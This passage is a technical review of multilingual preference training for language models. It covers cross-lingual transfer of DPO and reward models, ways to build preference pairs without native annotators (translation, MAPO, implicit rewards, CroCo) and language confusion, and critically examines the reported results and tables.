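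Pairs in other languages seem more useful when they supplement pairs in the target language. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, trained models in French, Catalan and Romanian, either on target-language pairs alone or on pairs in other Romance languages first. Starting with the other languages gave a higher win rate in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Romanian, with 4,000 target-language pairs and a Gemma 3 model of 270 million parameters, the win rate over the untrained model rose from 71.4% to 84.5%. The exception was French with the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model and 8,000 pairs, where the win rate fell from 64.9% to 56.9%. A reward model judged the responses. The runs with other languages had more training in total, so part of the gain may come from more data.

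The same researchers also tried meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ that can adapt quickly to any language. For each language, it minimises

L(θ − α × ∇L(θ))

averaged over the training languages, where L is the DPO loss in that language and α is the size of a trial update. The method judges θ by how well the model does after that update. With α = 0, this becomes ordinary joint training. Meta-learning did better than joint training when target-language data was limited, but with 40,000 pairs and BLOOM, joint training came out ahead in all three languages.

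### Why training might carry over

A language model uses the same weights for all its languages. Earlier research suggests that its middle layers represent meaning in largely the same way across languages, while the last layers turn that meaning into words of a particular language. If an insult has a similar internal representation in English and Spanish, an update that discourages it in English should have some effect in Spanish too.

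Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested this explanation. They trained several multilingual models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a harmless continuation as the chosen answer and a toxic one as the rejected. The models then wrote 25 short continuations for each of about 1,000 prompts per language. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over 17 languages.

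| Model | Before DPO | After English-only DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained small add-on modules for them, with under 2% of the parameters, instead of all the weights. By an automatic measure, the text also became less fluent.

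To find out how English training had changed the other languages, the researchers examined individual neurons in mGPT. Part of each layer's output is a sum,

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

in which a is a neuron's activation, the strength of its response to the text so far, and v is a fixed list of numbers that makes certain tokens more likely. A classifier trained on English comments helped the researchers find 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that both promoted toxic words and responded to the English prompts. Many of them promoted related words in several languages at once. They also responded to prompts in other languages, and their activations fell across all 17 languages after DPO.

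The researchers then lowered these 36 activations directly, without DPO. Average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to toxic text in many languages, but it doesn't prove that DPO works only through them.

If shared representations explain the transfer, it should be stronger in languages whose representations resemble those of English. Li and colleagues measured the resemblance by using mGPT's hidden states to match sentences with their English translations. Toxicity fell more in languages where the matching was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four with the least text in mGPT's initial training. Czech uses the Latin alphabet and is distantly related to English, so a shared script and language family evidently don't guarantee strong transfer.

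Lower toxicity is probably one of the easier things to transfer between languages, since the model only has to avoid certain kinds of words. To explain a tax form better in Korean, it also has to write good Korean.

### Judging answers in other languages

A reward model only has to judge answers, not write them, so its ability may transfer more easily. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs or on machine translations of those pairs into one of four languages. They measured how often each model picked the better answer in a translated test.

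| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained in the test language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained in English | Qwen2.5 3B, trained in the test language | Qwen2.5 3B, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

The English-trained models did better on average in every language. But they did poorly in Chinese chat, where their accuracy was 54.7% for Llama and 58.7% for Qwen, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The models trained on Chinese scored 68.7% and 69.8%. English training helped most with reasoning, which in this test includes programming. It raised Llama's accuracy on Chinese reasoning from 52.6% to 79.3%.

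These results compare original English pairs with machine translations. Translation errors may account for much of the English advantage, so pairs written by native speakers might still work better.

Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, that English training disturbs the model's existing representations least. They took the hidden states for the same passage in five languages, put them in a matrix and calculated

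s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

where s₁ to s₅ are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. The ratio approaches 1 when all five hidden states point in the same direction. It changed least in the English-trained reward models and rose most in the Korean-trained ones. Shared representations may therefore help transfer only as long as the model can still distinguish between languages. This is a correlation in two small models, though, and the researchers didn't test it by changing the representations directly.

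To make DPO pairs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. DPO on pairs labelled by the English-trained reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.3 points in Spanish. In all four languages, these pairs worked at least as well as pairs labelled by a reward model trained in the target language. Only the judging had to transfer from English, because the policy trained on answers in the language it would later use.

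### Gains that miss some languages

Even preference pairs in the target language don't guarantee an improvement. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, machine-translated 100 English safety pairs into six languages and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all 700 pairs. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in two tests that received an unsafe answer.

| Language | First test, before | First test, after DPO | Second test, before | Second test, after DPO |
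|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 5.6 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 40.1 | 8.8 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 48.6 | 18.2 |

In the first test, DPO made Chinese and Arabic answers much safer but left Swahili answers almost unchanged. Swahili improved in the second test, so the pairs had some effect, but it remained the least safe language. With Gemma-2-9B-it, which was already safer, DPO hardly changed the average, and the rate of unsafe Bengali answers in the first test rose from 20.3% to 23.8%.

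Poor translations may be part of the reason, but the same pairs gave better results with a different loss. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly a model favours the safe answer by the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. Before training, this difference was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili for Llama. Their method, Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO), moves the other languages towards the English value by minimising

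(β × difference in the target language − difference in English)²

A second term keeps the model's representations of English text close to their original state. After this training, the unsafe rate in the first test was 10.8% for Swahili and 12.4% for Bengali. The translated pairs were evidently good enough for a larger improvement than DPO had achieved.

General chat shows a similar pattern. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, translated about 3,000 English pairs into five languages with a version of GPT-5. For each language, they trained models on 90% of the translated pairs and the English originals, combining SFT and DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates against models trained with SFT alone, so a score below 50 means adding DPO made the answers worse.

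| Model | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.8 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.7 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 28.0 | 24.6 |

DPO improved all three models in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean but made them worse in Swahili and Bengali. Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training becomes unstable when a model knows a language poorly. The results fit that explanation, although some of the losses may have come from the judge penalising answers in the wrong language. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a model that started with better Swahili and Bengali might not have this problem.

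### Which languages affect each other

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used DPO to make a model stop giving particular answers, and so could measure transfer between individual languages. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about 200 invented authors in one language. For two of these invented authors, they then ran DPO in the same language or another, with a version of "I don't know" as the chosen answer and the correct answer as the rejected one. A separate loss term preserved the model's knowledge of the other invented authors.

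The table shows how DPO changed the model's score, out of 100, on questions about the two authors, asked in the language in which the model had learned the facts. A larger drop means a stronger effect.

| Facts learned in (score before DPO) | DPO in English | DPO in Chinese | DPO in German | DPO in Russian | DPO in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
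| German (90) | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish (99) | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Training in another language always had a smaller effect than training in the language of the facts. Transfer was also asymmetric, as DPO in English lowered the German score by 41 points, but DPO in German lowered the English score by only 17. Training in other languages had no clear effect on facts learned in Chinese.

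Xiang and colleagues conclude that transfer is strongest between languages with a common family or script. English shares both with German, only the family with Russian, and only the script with Turkish. The general pattern supports this conclusion, but five languages are too few to separate the effects of family and script from other influences, such as how much text in each language was in the model's initial training data. The largest transfer was from English to Turkish, which belong to different families, but the differences between languages in the English row are within the margin of error.

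Further tests suggest that transfer fails when the model has to give its answer in the other language. After learning the facts in English, the model scored only 11 on German questions, but its score rose by 61 points when the researchers told it to answer those questions in English. It could therefore understand the questions and retrieve the facts. DPO also changed the model's late layers much more than its early and middle ones. If preference training mostly affects how a model turns shared meaning into words, its effects could easily remain limited to one language.

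Two other unlearning methods, one of which simply lowers the probability of the correct answer, transferred across languages in similar patterns, so the unevenness doesn't seem to come from the DPO loss itself.

Lin and colleagues found no clear effect of linguistic distance in their meta-learning experiment. They trained BLOOM on one of three groups of four languages, then on 100 French pairs. The group of Romance languages gave no clear advantage over the group of Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or the group of Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. The final French training may have reduced any difference between the groups, and French was the only target language. Still, a team should not reject good pairs just because they come from an unrelated language.

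### Reinforcement learning without English prompts

If DPO's limits came from its fixed pairs, reinforcement learning might avoid them. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method similar to RLOO. The prompts were generated puzzles whose answers a program could check. The researchers trained each model separately in each of 11 languages and once on a mixture of all 11. In the runs described here, they also gave correct answers a reward when the model reasoned in English.

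Gains carried over well between languages on new examples of the puzzles used in training. Averaged over the nine models, English-only training raised scores by 22.9 points in German and 17.3 in Swahili. Training in Swahili raised the Swahili score by 32.2 points, but the mixture, which split a fixed amount of training between Swahili and other languages, raised it by only 20.7.

Maths tests gave a very different result for some models. The table shows scores in languages other than the training language, averaged over the 11 single-language runs. The "Base" models had received only initial training, while the others had already been trained in later stages to reason through problems.

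| Model | Change in easy maths | Hard maths before | Hard maths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +51.4 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +59.9 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +49.3 | 4.2 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | 26.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.5 | 38.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.5 | 39.6 | 21.5 |

The models that had already learned to reason lost about half their ability in hard maths, though they improved slightly in easy maths. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, they ended up almost level with the Base models, as if the new training had replaced the skills from earlier stages. The damage was severe in many languages when the training prompts included no English. English-only training mostly prevented it, but the mixture, in which about one prompt in 11 was English, protected the models less.

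Uneven transfer and damage to other languages can therefore occur with reinforcement learning as well as DPO. The experiment included no DPO runs, so it doesn't show which method is more prone to them. Dobler and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, which might have limited the losses, and trained each model only once per setting. A team training a capable model in Swahili would still be wise to include English prompts and to test difficult tasks in several languages, since these losses didn't show up on easy maths.

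## Making preference pairs without native annotators

In most languages, hardly anyone pays native speakers to write or label preference pairs. Researchers have instead translated English pairs, or had a model generate answers and judged them with something cheaper than a human, such as a translation model, a reward model trained on English or a program that checks for obvious mistakes.

### Translating English pairs

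The most direct method is to translate the prompt and both answers and keep the original label. This quickly produces a lot of data. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on a family of Hebrew models, describes using the team's own 24-billion-parameter base model to translate 150,000 pairs from a public English collection of nearly 300,000. The final data was half English and half Hebrew.

A preference label stays valid only if translation preserves the difference between the two answers. Suppose an English annotator rejected an answer for its clumsy grammar. A good translator will probably correct the grammar, so the two translations will be equally fluent and the label will be meaningless. A translation error in the chosen answer can also make it worse than the rejected one.

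Translated text also tends to have a recognisable style, with phrasing carried over from the source language. When one translator produces both answers, they share this style, so DPO should do little to push the policy towards or away from it, whereas SFT on the same text would train the policy to copy it.

### Agreement with an English answer

She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, translated only the questions and used a model's English solutions to rank its solutions in other languages. For each maths problem, the model writes a solution in English and several in, say, Swahili. A small translation model then calculates

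P(English solution | Swahili solution)

which is the probability of producing exactly that English text as a translation of the Swahili one. In each pair of Swahili solutions, the one with the higher probability becomes the chosen answer. Ten solutions give 45 pairs.

Suppose the English solution halves 48 to get 24. The translation model might assign the English text a log-probability of −20 given a Swahili solution that also halves 48, and −45 given one that doubles it. The higher score identifies the first Swahili solution as the better match, so the model doesn't need to be able to do arithmetic.

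She et al. ran three rounds of DPO, each with new samples from the latest policy, on 1,700 problems in nine languages other than English. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by MathOctopus 7B, a maths model based on Llama 2. Neither the model's earlier SFT nor DPO used problems from the MSVAMP collection.

| Language | MSVAMP, before | MSVAMP, after | MGSM, before | MGSM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
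| Bengali | 27.7 | 48.8 | 29.2 | 30.8 |
| Swahili | 39.4 | 56.0 | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| French | 45.3 | 60.8 | 43.2 | 40.8 |
| English | 46.4 | 58.4 | 52.0 | 45.6 |
| Average of ten languages | 41.2 | 57.4 | 39.5 | 41.6 |

The gains on MSVAMP are large, but on MGSM the average hardly moved and English got worse. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so the English loss is 16 problems. A stronger model based on Mistral 7B improved on both tests, from 59.0% to 74.6% on MSVAMP and from 58.0% to 67.3% on MGSM. SFT on MathOctopus 7B's own correct solutions scored lower than DPO, at 48.7% on MSVAMP and 34.4% on MGSM. These base models date from 2023, so the comparison between methods is now more interesting than the scores.

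The score measures agreement with the English solution, not correctness. MathOctopus 7B solved fewer than half of the English MSVAMP problems before DPO, and when an English solution is wrong, the method favours the Swahili solution that repeats the mistake. The method may still work because correct solutions resemble one another more than wrong ones do. This advantage largely disappears outside maths, where a good Swahili poem, for example, need not be a translation of the one the model wrote in English.

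### An English policy as the judge

A policy trained with DPO in English has an implicit reward that can score new answers. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to label answers in other languages. The starting point was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been through SFT and DPO on open English data.

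They translated 3,000 English prompts, and the policy wrote ten answers to each prompt in each language. To score a Spanish answer y, they combined it with the English version of the prompt and an instruction to answer only in Spanish. The score is

β × log [π(y | English prompt) / π_ref(y | English prompt)] − α × length of y

where π_ref is the SFT model from before DPO, and the last term counteracts a preference for long answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The team trained on these pairs with DPO and an imitation term for the chosen answer, then repeated the process with new answers.

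If β is 0.1 and α is 0.001 per token, a 300-token answer whose log-probability rises from −195 under the reference model to −180 under the policy scores 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. A 100-token answer whose log-probability rises from −70 to −60 scores 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the longer answer scores higher.

Yang and colleagues checked 100 pairs per language against GPT-4o's verdicts. The table gives the percentage of labels on which GPT-4o agreed.

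| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, English prompt | 71 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| Implicit reward, prompt in the answer's language | 71 | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| Implicit reward, answer translated into English | 71 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| Separate reward model | 65 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

Each figure has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the method's lead outside English over the separate reward model is uncertain. Translating the answers first produced labels no better than guesses, which Yang and colleagues blame on distortion in the translations. An implicit reward compares two probabilities of the same exact wording, so it may be especially sensitive to rewording.

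After two rounds, the average length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on X-AlpacaEval, a multilingual version of AlpacaEval, rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. German gained the most, from 10.2% to 17.9%, and English rose from 17.2% to 21.2%. Without length control, the average almost doubled, from 13.7% to 26.4%, but answers also became a third longer. In a one-round comparison, labels based on translated answers made every language except English worse, which suggests that label accuracy mattered.

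A separate run covered three languages with less training data. The uncorrected win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. Longer answers may account for part of these gains. The small gain in Swahili also suggests a limit of self-generated pairs, which is that the preferred answer will be poor if all ten answers are.

### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

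All these methods mislabel some pairs. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, tried to reduce the damage by changing the loss to

−log σ(β × [log π(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x)] + α × log π(y_c | x) / log π(y_r | x))

There is no reference model. The added ratio shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, because log-probabilities are negative, although the researchers describe it as a measure of confidence that grows. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, the ratio is 0.8, and if the values are swapped, it is 1.25.

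In the loss, z is everything inside σ. With the researchers' settings of β = 0.1 and α = 2, the ratio affects the weight σ(−z) as follows.

| Chosen | Rejected | Weight without the ratio | Weight with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −50 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| −50 | −40 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

The weight falls by a factor of about four in both cases, so the ratio acts much like a constant and does little to separate clear pairs from doubtful ones. The ratio also lowers the loss before training starts. When both answers have the same log-probability, the loss is 0.127 instead of 0.693, which probably explains much of the lower training loss that Pokharel and colleagues report.

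There is a further side effect on short answers. The ratio changes the upward push on the chosen answer from β to

β − α / |log π(y_r | x)|

before the weight applies. With a rejected answer at −50, the push falls from 0.1 to 0.06. At −10 it becomes −0.1, so training would make the chosen answer less likely. A short, predictable sentence can easily have a log-probability of −10.

The training data consisted of 800 machine translations from English into eight languages, each paired with a human translator's corrected version. The corrected translation was the chosen answer and the uncorrected one was the rejected answer. This method reuses work that people did for another purpose, and the rejected answers contain realistic mistakes. However, some corrections change nothing. In one of the paper's two sample pairs, the chosen and rejected texts are identical.

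On a multilingual chat test scored from 1 to 10, the original Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 7.03 over seven languages, compared with 7.09 after DPO and 7.40 after CAPO. The German score fell from 7.43 to 7.07 with CAPO. The paper also reports 16% higher reward accuracy for CAPO than for DPO, but it calculates accuracy without a reference model, which matches CAPO's loss and not DPO's. Replacing the ratio with a constant would show whether the confidence measure contributes anything. Until someone runs that test, cleaning the pairs looks like a safer remedy than CAPO's loss.

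### Labels from obvious mistakes

For some tasks, a program can find many bad answers without a judge. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, used this to improve GaMS-9B-Instruct, a Slovene model based on Gemma 2, as a translator from English. GaMS and another open model, EuroLLM-9B, each translated Wikipedia and news articles. About 35,000 pairs came out of this, from four sources:

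- In 22%, one translation was in Slovene and the other in a different language.
- In 3%, one was complete and the other less than half as long as the original.
- In 20%, the rejected text was a copy of the chosen one with an unwanted opening such as "Slovene translation:".
- In 55%, neither had an obvious fault, but their scores from COMET, a model that estimates translation quality, differed by more than 0.05.

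On 500 new Wikipedia articles, the share of GaMS's translations that were in the wrong language or cut short fell from 13% to 0.8%, compared with 1.4% for EuroLLM. On the articles that every model translated without these errors, GaMS's COMET score rose from 0.722 to 0.757, while EuroLLM scored 0.727. The drop in errors is convincing because a program can check for them. The higher COMET score is weaker evidence because COMET was also used to label more than half of the training pairs.

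The improvement was much smaller on SloBench, an independent test with single sentences. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 0.277 to 0.281, still below EuroLLM's 0.293. Vajda and colleagues point out that the original model made fewer obvious mistakes on short texts, so there was less to correct. Making the data took about 12 GPU-hours and the final training run took 112, which is within reach of a small university group.

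Another shortcut is to assume that a strong model's answer beats a weak model's. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) did this in *AFRILANGTUTOR* for tutors that teach ten African languages to English speakers. They gave the generating models dictionary entries that native speakers had checked. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chosen answers and small Llama and Gemma models wrote the rejected ones, which produced about 3,000 pairs per language.

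DPO alone raised Llama-3-8B's overlap with the reference answers from 25.5 to 25.9 on a 100-point scale. SFT raised it to 28.5, and SFT followed by DPO to 30.0. Belay and colleagues conclude that DPO can't replace SFT when a model lacks basic knowledge of a language. The reference answers come from the same generated dataset, so some of the gain may come from copying Gemini's wording.

### CroCo's pairs from the model's own answers

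The most extensive test so far of pairs without native annotators is CroCo, by Zhang and colleagues. They used the pairing rule that Xiao and colleagues had developed in English. The procedure was as follows:

1. They drew 20,000 English prompts from the instruction data for Olmo 3 and translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish.
2. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each of the seven languages, or 1.28 million per language.
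3. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the answers. All its preference data was in English, but it was built on Qwen3-8B, which is multilingual.
4. The answer with the highest score became the chosen one, and the answer closest to two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ) became the rejected one.
5. The model trained on the pairs with DPO for one pass, with a batch size of 64 and β = 0.1.

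In one example, about making a video go viral on Facebook, the low-scoring answer was largely incoherent and the high-scoring one gave structured advice.

For a prompt about something unsafe, all the sample answers were refusals, and the low-scoring ones were just shorter. In the English experiments on likelihood displacement, training on pairs of two refusals made models refuse less often. CroCo's evaluations don't measure refusals, so they wouldn't show whether the same happened there.

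The researchers trained small add-on modules, not the full weights, for EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, either in one language at a time or in all seven together. In the seminar slides for *Contrastive Self-Distillation for Multilingual Preference Tuning*, Zhang (2026) puts the time for generating 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts at about ten hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

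### Why SFT did so much worse

Zhang and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on translated answers from the original dataset and with SFT on the model's own highest-scoring answer to each prompt. EuroEval, a set of 32 tests in the seven languages, mostly covers knowledge and language understanding. The table gives the change in score from the original model, averaged over the languages.

| Training | EuroLLM-9B, one language | EuroLLM-9B, all seven | Aya 3B, one language | Aya 3B, all seven |
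|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on translated answers | −3.1 | −6.3 | −4.9 | −7.5 |
| SFT on the model's best answers | −0.8 | 0.0 | −6.1 | −7.4 |
| DPO | +0.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

DPO never lowered the score in any individual language by more than 1.3 points, while SFT on translations lowered it by up to 11.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DPO's comparison between answers, which stays informative even when translation adds noise. But the SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times as high as the DPO runs. The Aya model lost six to seven points from imitating its own best answers, which contained no translated text, and this suggests that overly large updates were a cause. Although the team chose its settings after a search, an SFT run with a lower learning rate would have made the comparison fairer.

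The gains from DPO on EuroEval were small. No Aya score moved by more than 0.6 points, and only seven of 14 rose, although the count given in the paper's text is 11. EuroLLM's largest gain was 3.6 points in Italian after training on Italian alone. It came mostly from one knowledge test, where the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. Without Italian, the average gain from single-language training drops from 0.7 to 0.2 points. A ten-point fall on one Spanish test outweighed gains on the other three. On Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not used in DPO training, the gains were 0.5 points or less. DPO did little harm to the abilities EuroEval tests, but there is no good evidence that it improved them.

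The paper also reports that models from the MAPO and implicit-reward projects scored below EuroLLM. Those models were trained from different base models, so their scores can't show which method makes better pairs.

### Two judges, two verdicts

The results look better on open-ended tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared the jointly trained models with the originals on 498 prompts per language, covering coding, creative writing and maths. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Magistral Small, gave the following length-controlled win rates.

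| Language | EuroLLM-9B, Qwen | EuroLLM-9B, Magistral | Aya 3B, Qwen | Aya 3B, Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |

With Qwen as the judge, the trained model won in every case. With Magistral as the judge, the trained EuroLLM also won, by smaller margins than with Qwen in every language except English, but the trained Aya showed little improvement and lost to the original in Danish and English. The standard error for EuroLLM with the Qwen judge is up to 2.7 points, so a single result such as 53.8% could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for seven results in the same direction, though the languages share translated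 prompts, so the results are not fully independent.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that Magistral is the weaker judge. On a translated test where the better answer was known, Magistral picked it 78.9% of the time on average across 23 languages, compared with 90.8% for Qwen. The judges may also disagree because the reward model that labelled the training pairs was built on an earlier Qwen model, which could lead the Qwen judge to favour similar answers. The study had no human raters, so the size of the improvement remains uncertain, especially for Aya.

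Whether DPO brought the models closer to larger ones also depended on the judge. EuroLLM's gap to Gemma 3 12B narrowed in five of seven languages with Qwen as the judge, but only in English with Magistral.

### Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh

The same researchers trained EuroLLM-9B separately on four lower-resource languages. DPO improved on the original model in all four, with the largest gains in Galician and Welsh, and beat both kinds of SFT. It also narrowed the gap to Gemma 3 12B in Galician and Maltese. The paper is inconsistent about Irish. With Magistral as the judge, the trained model beat Gemma 3 in Galician.

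These results are encouraging for languages with very little preference data, but all four languages tested are European and use the Latin script. In the seminar slides, Zhang says that the method succeeds only if the reward model scores answers well in the target language and the model being trained already has some ability in it. Many languages would not meet both conditions.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

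Further runs with EuroLLM-9B changed one part of the procedure at a time. The first compared DPO on English prompts and answers with DPO in the target language.

| Test language | DPO in English | DPO in the test language |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 |

Target-language DPO did better than English-only DPO in four of six languages, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most direct evidence that DPO tolerates translation noise. But its average advantage comes entirely from Italian. Over the other five languages, English-only DPO gained an average of 0.6 points and target-language DPO 0.3. The corresponding SFT runs give firmer evidence that translation does harm. Training on the English answers lowered scores by an average of 1.8 points over the six languages,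 while training on their translations lowered them by 3.6.

The second change was to the language of the prompt. In the joint dataset, the two answers in a pair can be in different languages. When the prompt was in the same language as the chosen answer, the average score over the seven languages rose by 0.4 points. It fell by 0.6 when the prompt language was chosen at random, and by 0.9 when the prompt was in the rejected answer's language, with a loss of 4.7 in French. Italian was again an exception, gaining 7.3 points when the prompt matched the rejected answer's language, which the researchers attribute to the small number of Italian tests. The general pattern makes sense, because a prompt in the rejected answer's language teaches the model to reply in a language the user didn't choose.

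In the third test, EuroLLM trained on answers written by the Aya model, and joint training gained 0.2 points on average instead of 0.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that answers have to come from the model in training, and that the quality of Aya's answers doesn't explain the smaller gain. The test can't separate these two explanations, because the Aya model is much smaller and its answers also had lower reward scores. The difference in gains is also too small to be strong evidence.

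Online DPO brought no improvement on the Danish tests. With 16 new answers per prompt, it stayed within 0.2 points of the original model, while offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by its 200th update. The researchers suggest that repeated use of the reward model amplifies its biases, but they tested one language and describe the result as only suggestive. Online DPO clearly helped Apertus, whose offline pairs came from other models. In contrast, CroCo's offline pairs already contain the model's own answers, so online training had less to add.

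### Is it enough to rank answers within a language?

According to Zhang and colleagues, a reward model trained on English is enough because it only has to rank answers correctly within each language. It can score every Danish answer too low, as long as it scores better Danish answers higher than worse ones.

For pairs in a single language, shifting or rescaling all the reward model's scores doesn't change which answers are picked. Suppose the model gives every Danish answer half the score it deserves, minus 4. The mean, the standard deviation and the target of μ − 2σ all change in step, so the rule picks the same two answers. The DPO loss then uses only the labels, not the scores. But if the reward model puts the answers in the wrong order, the wrong answer can be labelled as chosen.

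The paper's evidence that the reward model ranks answers correctly is mostly indirect. Average reward scores for EuroLLM's answers differ by at most 0.9 points between languages, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within each language, but random scoring could produce the same distributions. The reward model's accuracy of 90% to 91% on translated pairs in German, French, Italian, Dutch and Spanish is better evidence. But those pairs may be easier to rank than 64 answers from one model, and the paper gives no separate figures for Danish or the four low-resource languages.

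The joint runs don't test the explanation properly. If the program picks the best answer to a prompt from several languages, the reward model has to compare answers across languages, and a small bias towards one language can decide the result. The paper reports that every language appears at comparable rates among chosen and rejected answers. In Zhang's earlier slides, English supplies 7,284 of about 20,000 chosen answers, or 36%, while an equal share would be 14%. The slides may describe an earlier version of the data, but they show why comparisons between languages need checking.

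The single-language runs fit the explanation better, especially those in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, where both answers in each pair were in the same language and DPO improved open-ended writing. Native speakers could test the explanation by judging a few hundred pairs of the model's own answers in each language. If their choices matched the reward model's, and DPO with random labels brought no gain, the case for ranking within a language would be much stronger.

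## Rejected examples that teach the model which language to answer in

A multilingual model can give a good answer in the wrong language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, called this language confusion and distinguished three levels:

- The whole answer is in the wrong language, such as an English reply to an Arabic question.
- Some lines are in the right language and others are not.
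- Isolated foreign words appear in text that is otherwise in the right language.

The term covers only unwanted mixing. An explanation of programming in Hebrew may well need the word "Python".

They measured the second and third levels separately. The line pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language. The word pass rate is the share of those answers that also contain no stray words. If 80 of 100 answers pass the line test and 8 of those 80 contain a stray word, the line pass rate is 80% and the word pass rate is 90%.

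In 2024, training centred on English could make a model much worse at answering in the right language. In six Asian and Middle Eastern languages, the line pass rate was 94.7% for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 12.1% for the chat version, which tended to reply in English. To look for the cause, Marchisio and colleagues trained the base version of Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model, in several ways.

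| Training | Line pass rate | Word pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 98.7 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 96.2 |
| English SFT, then English preference training | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Multilingual SFT, then multilingual preference training | 98.9 | 93.4 |

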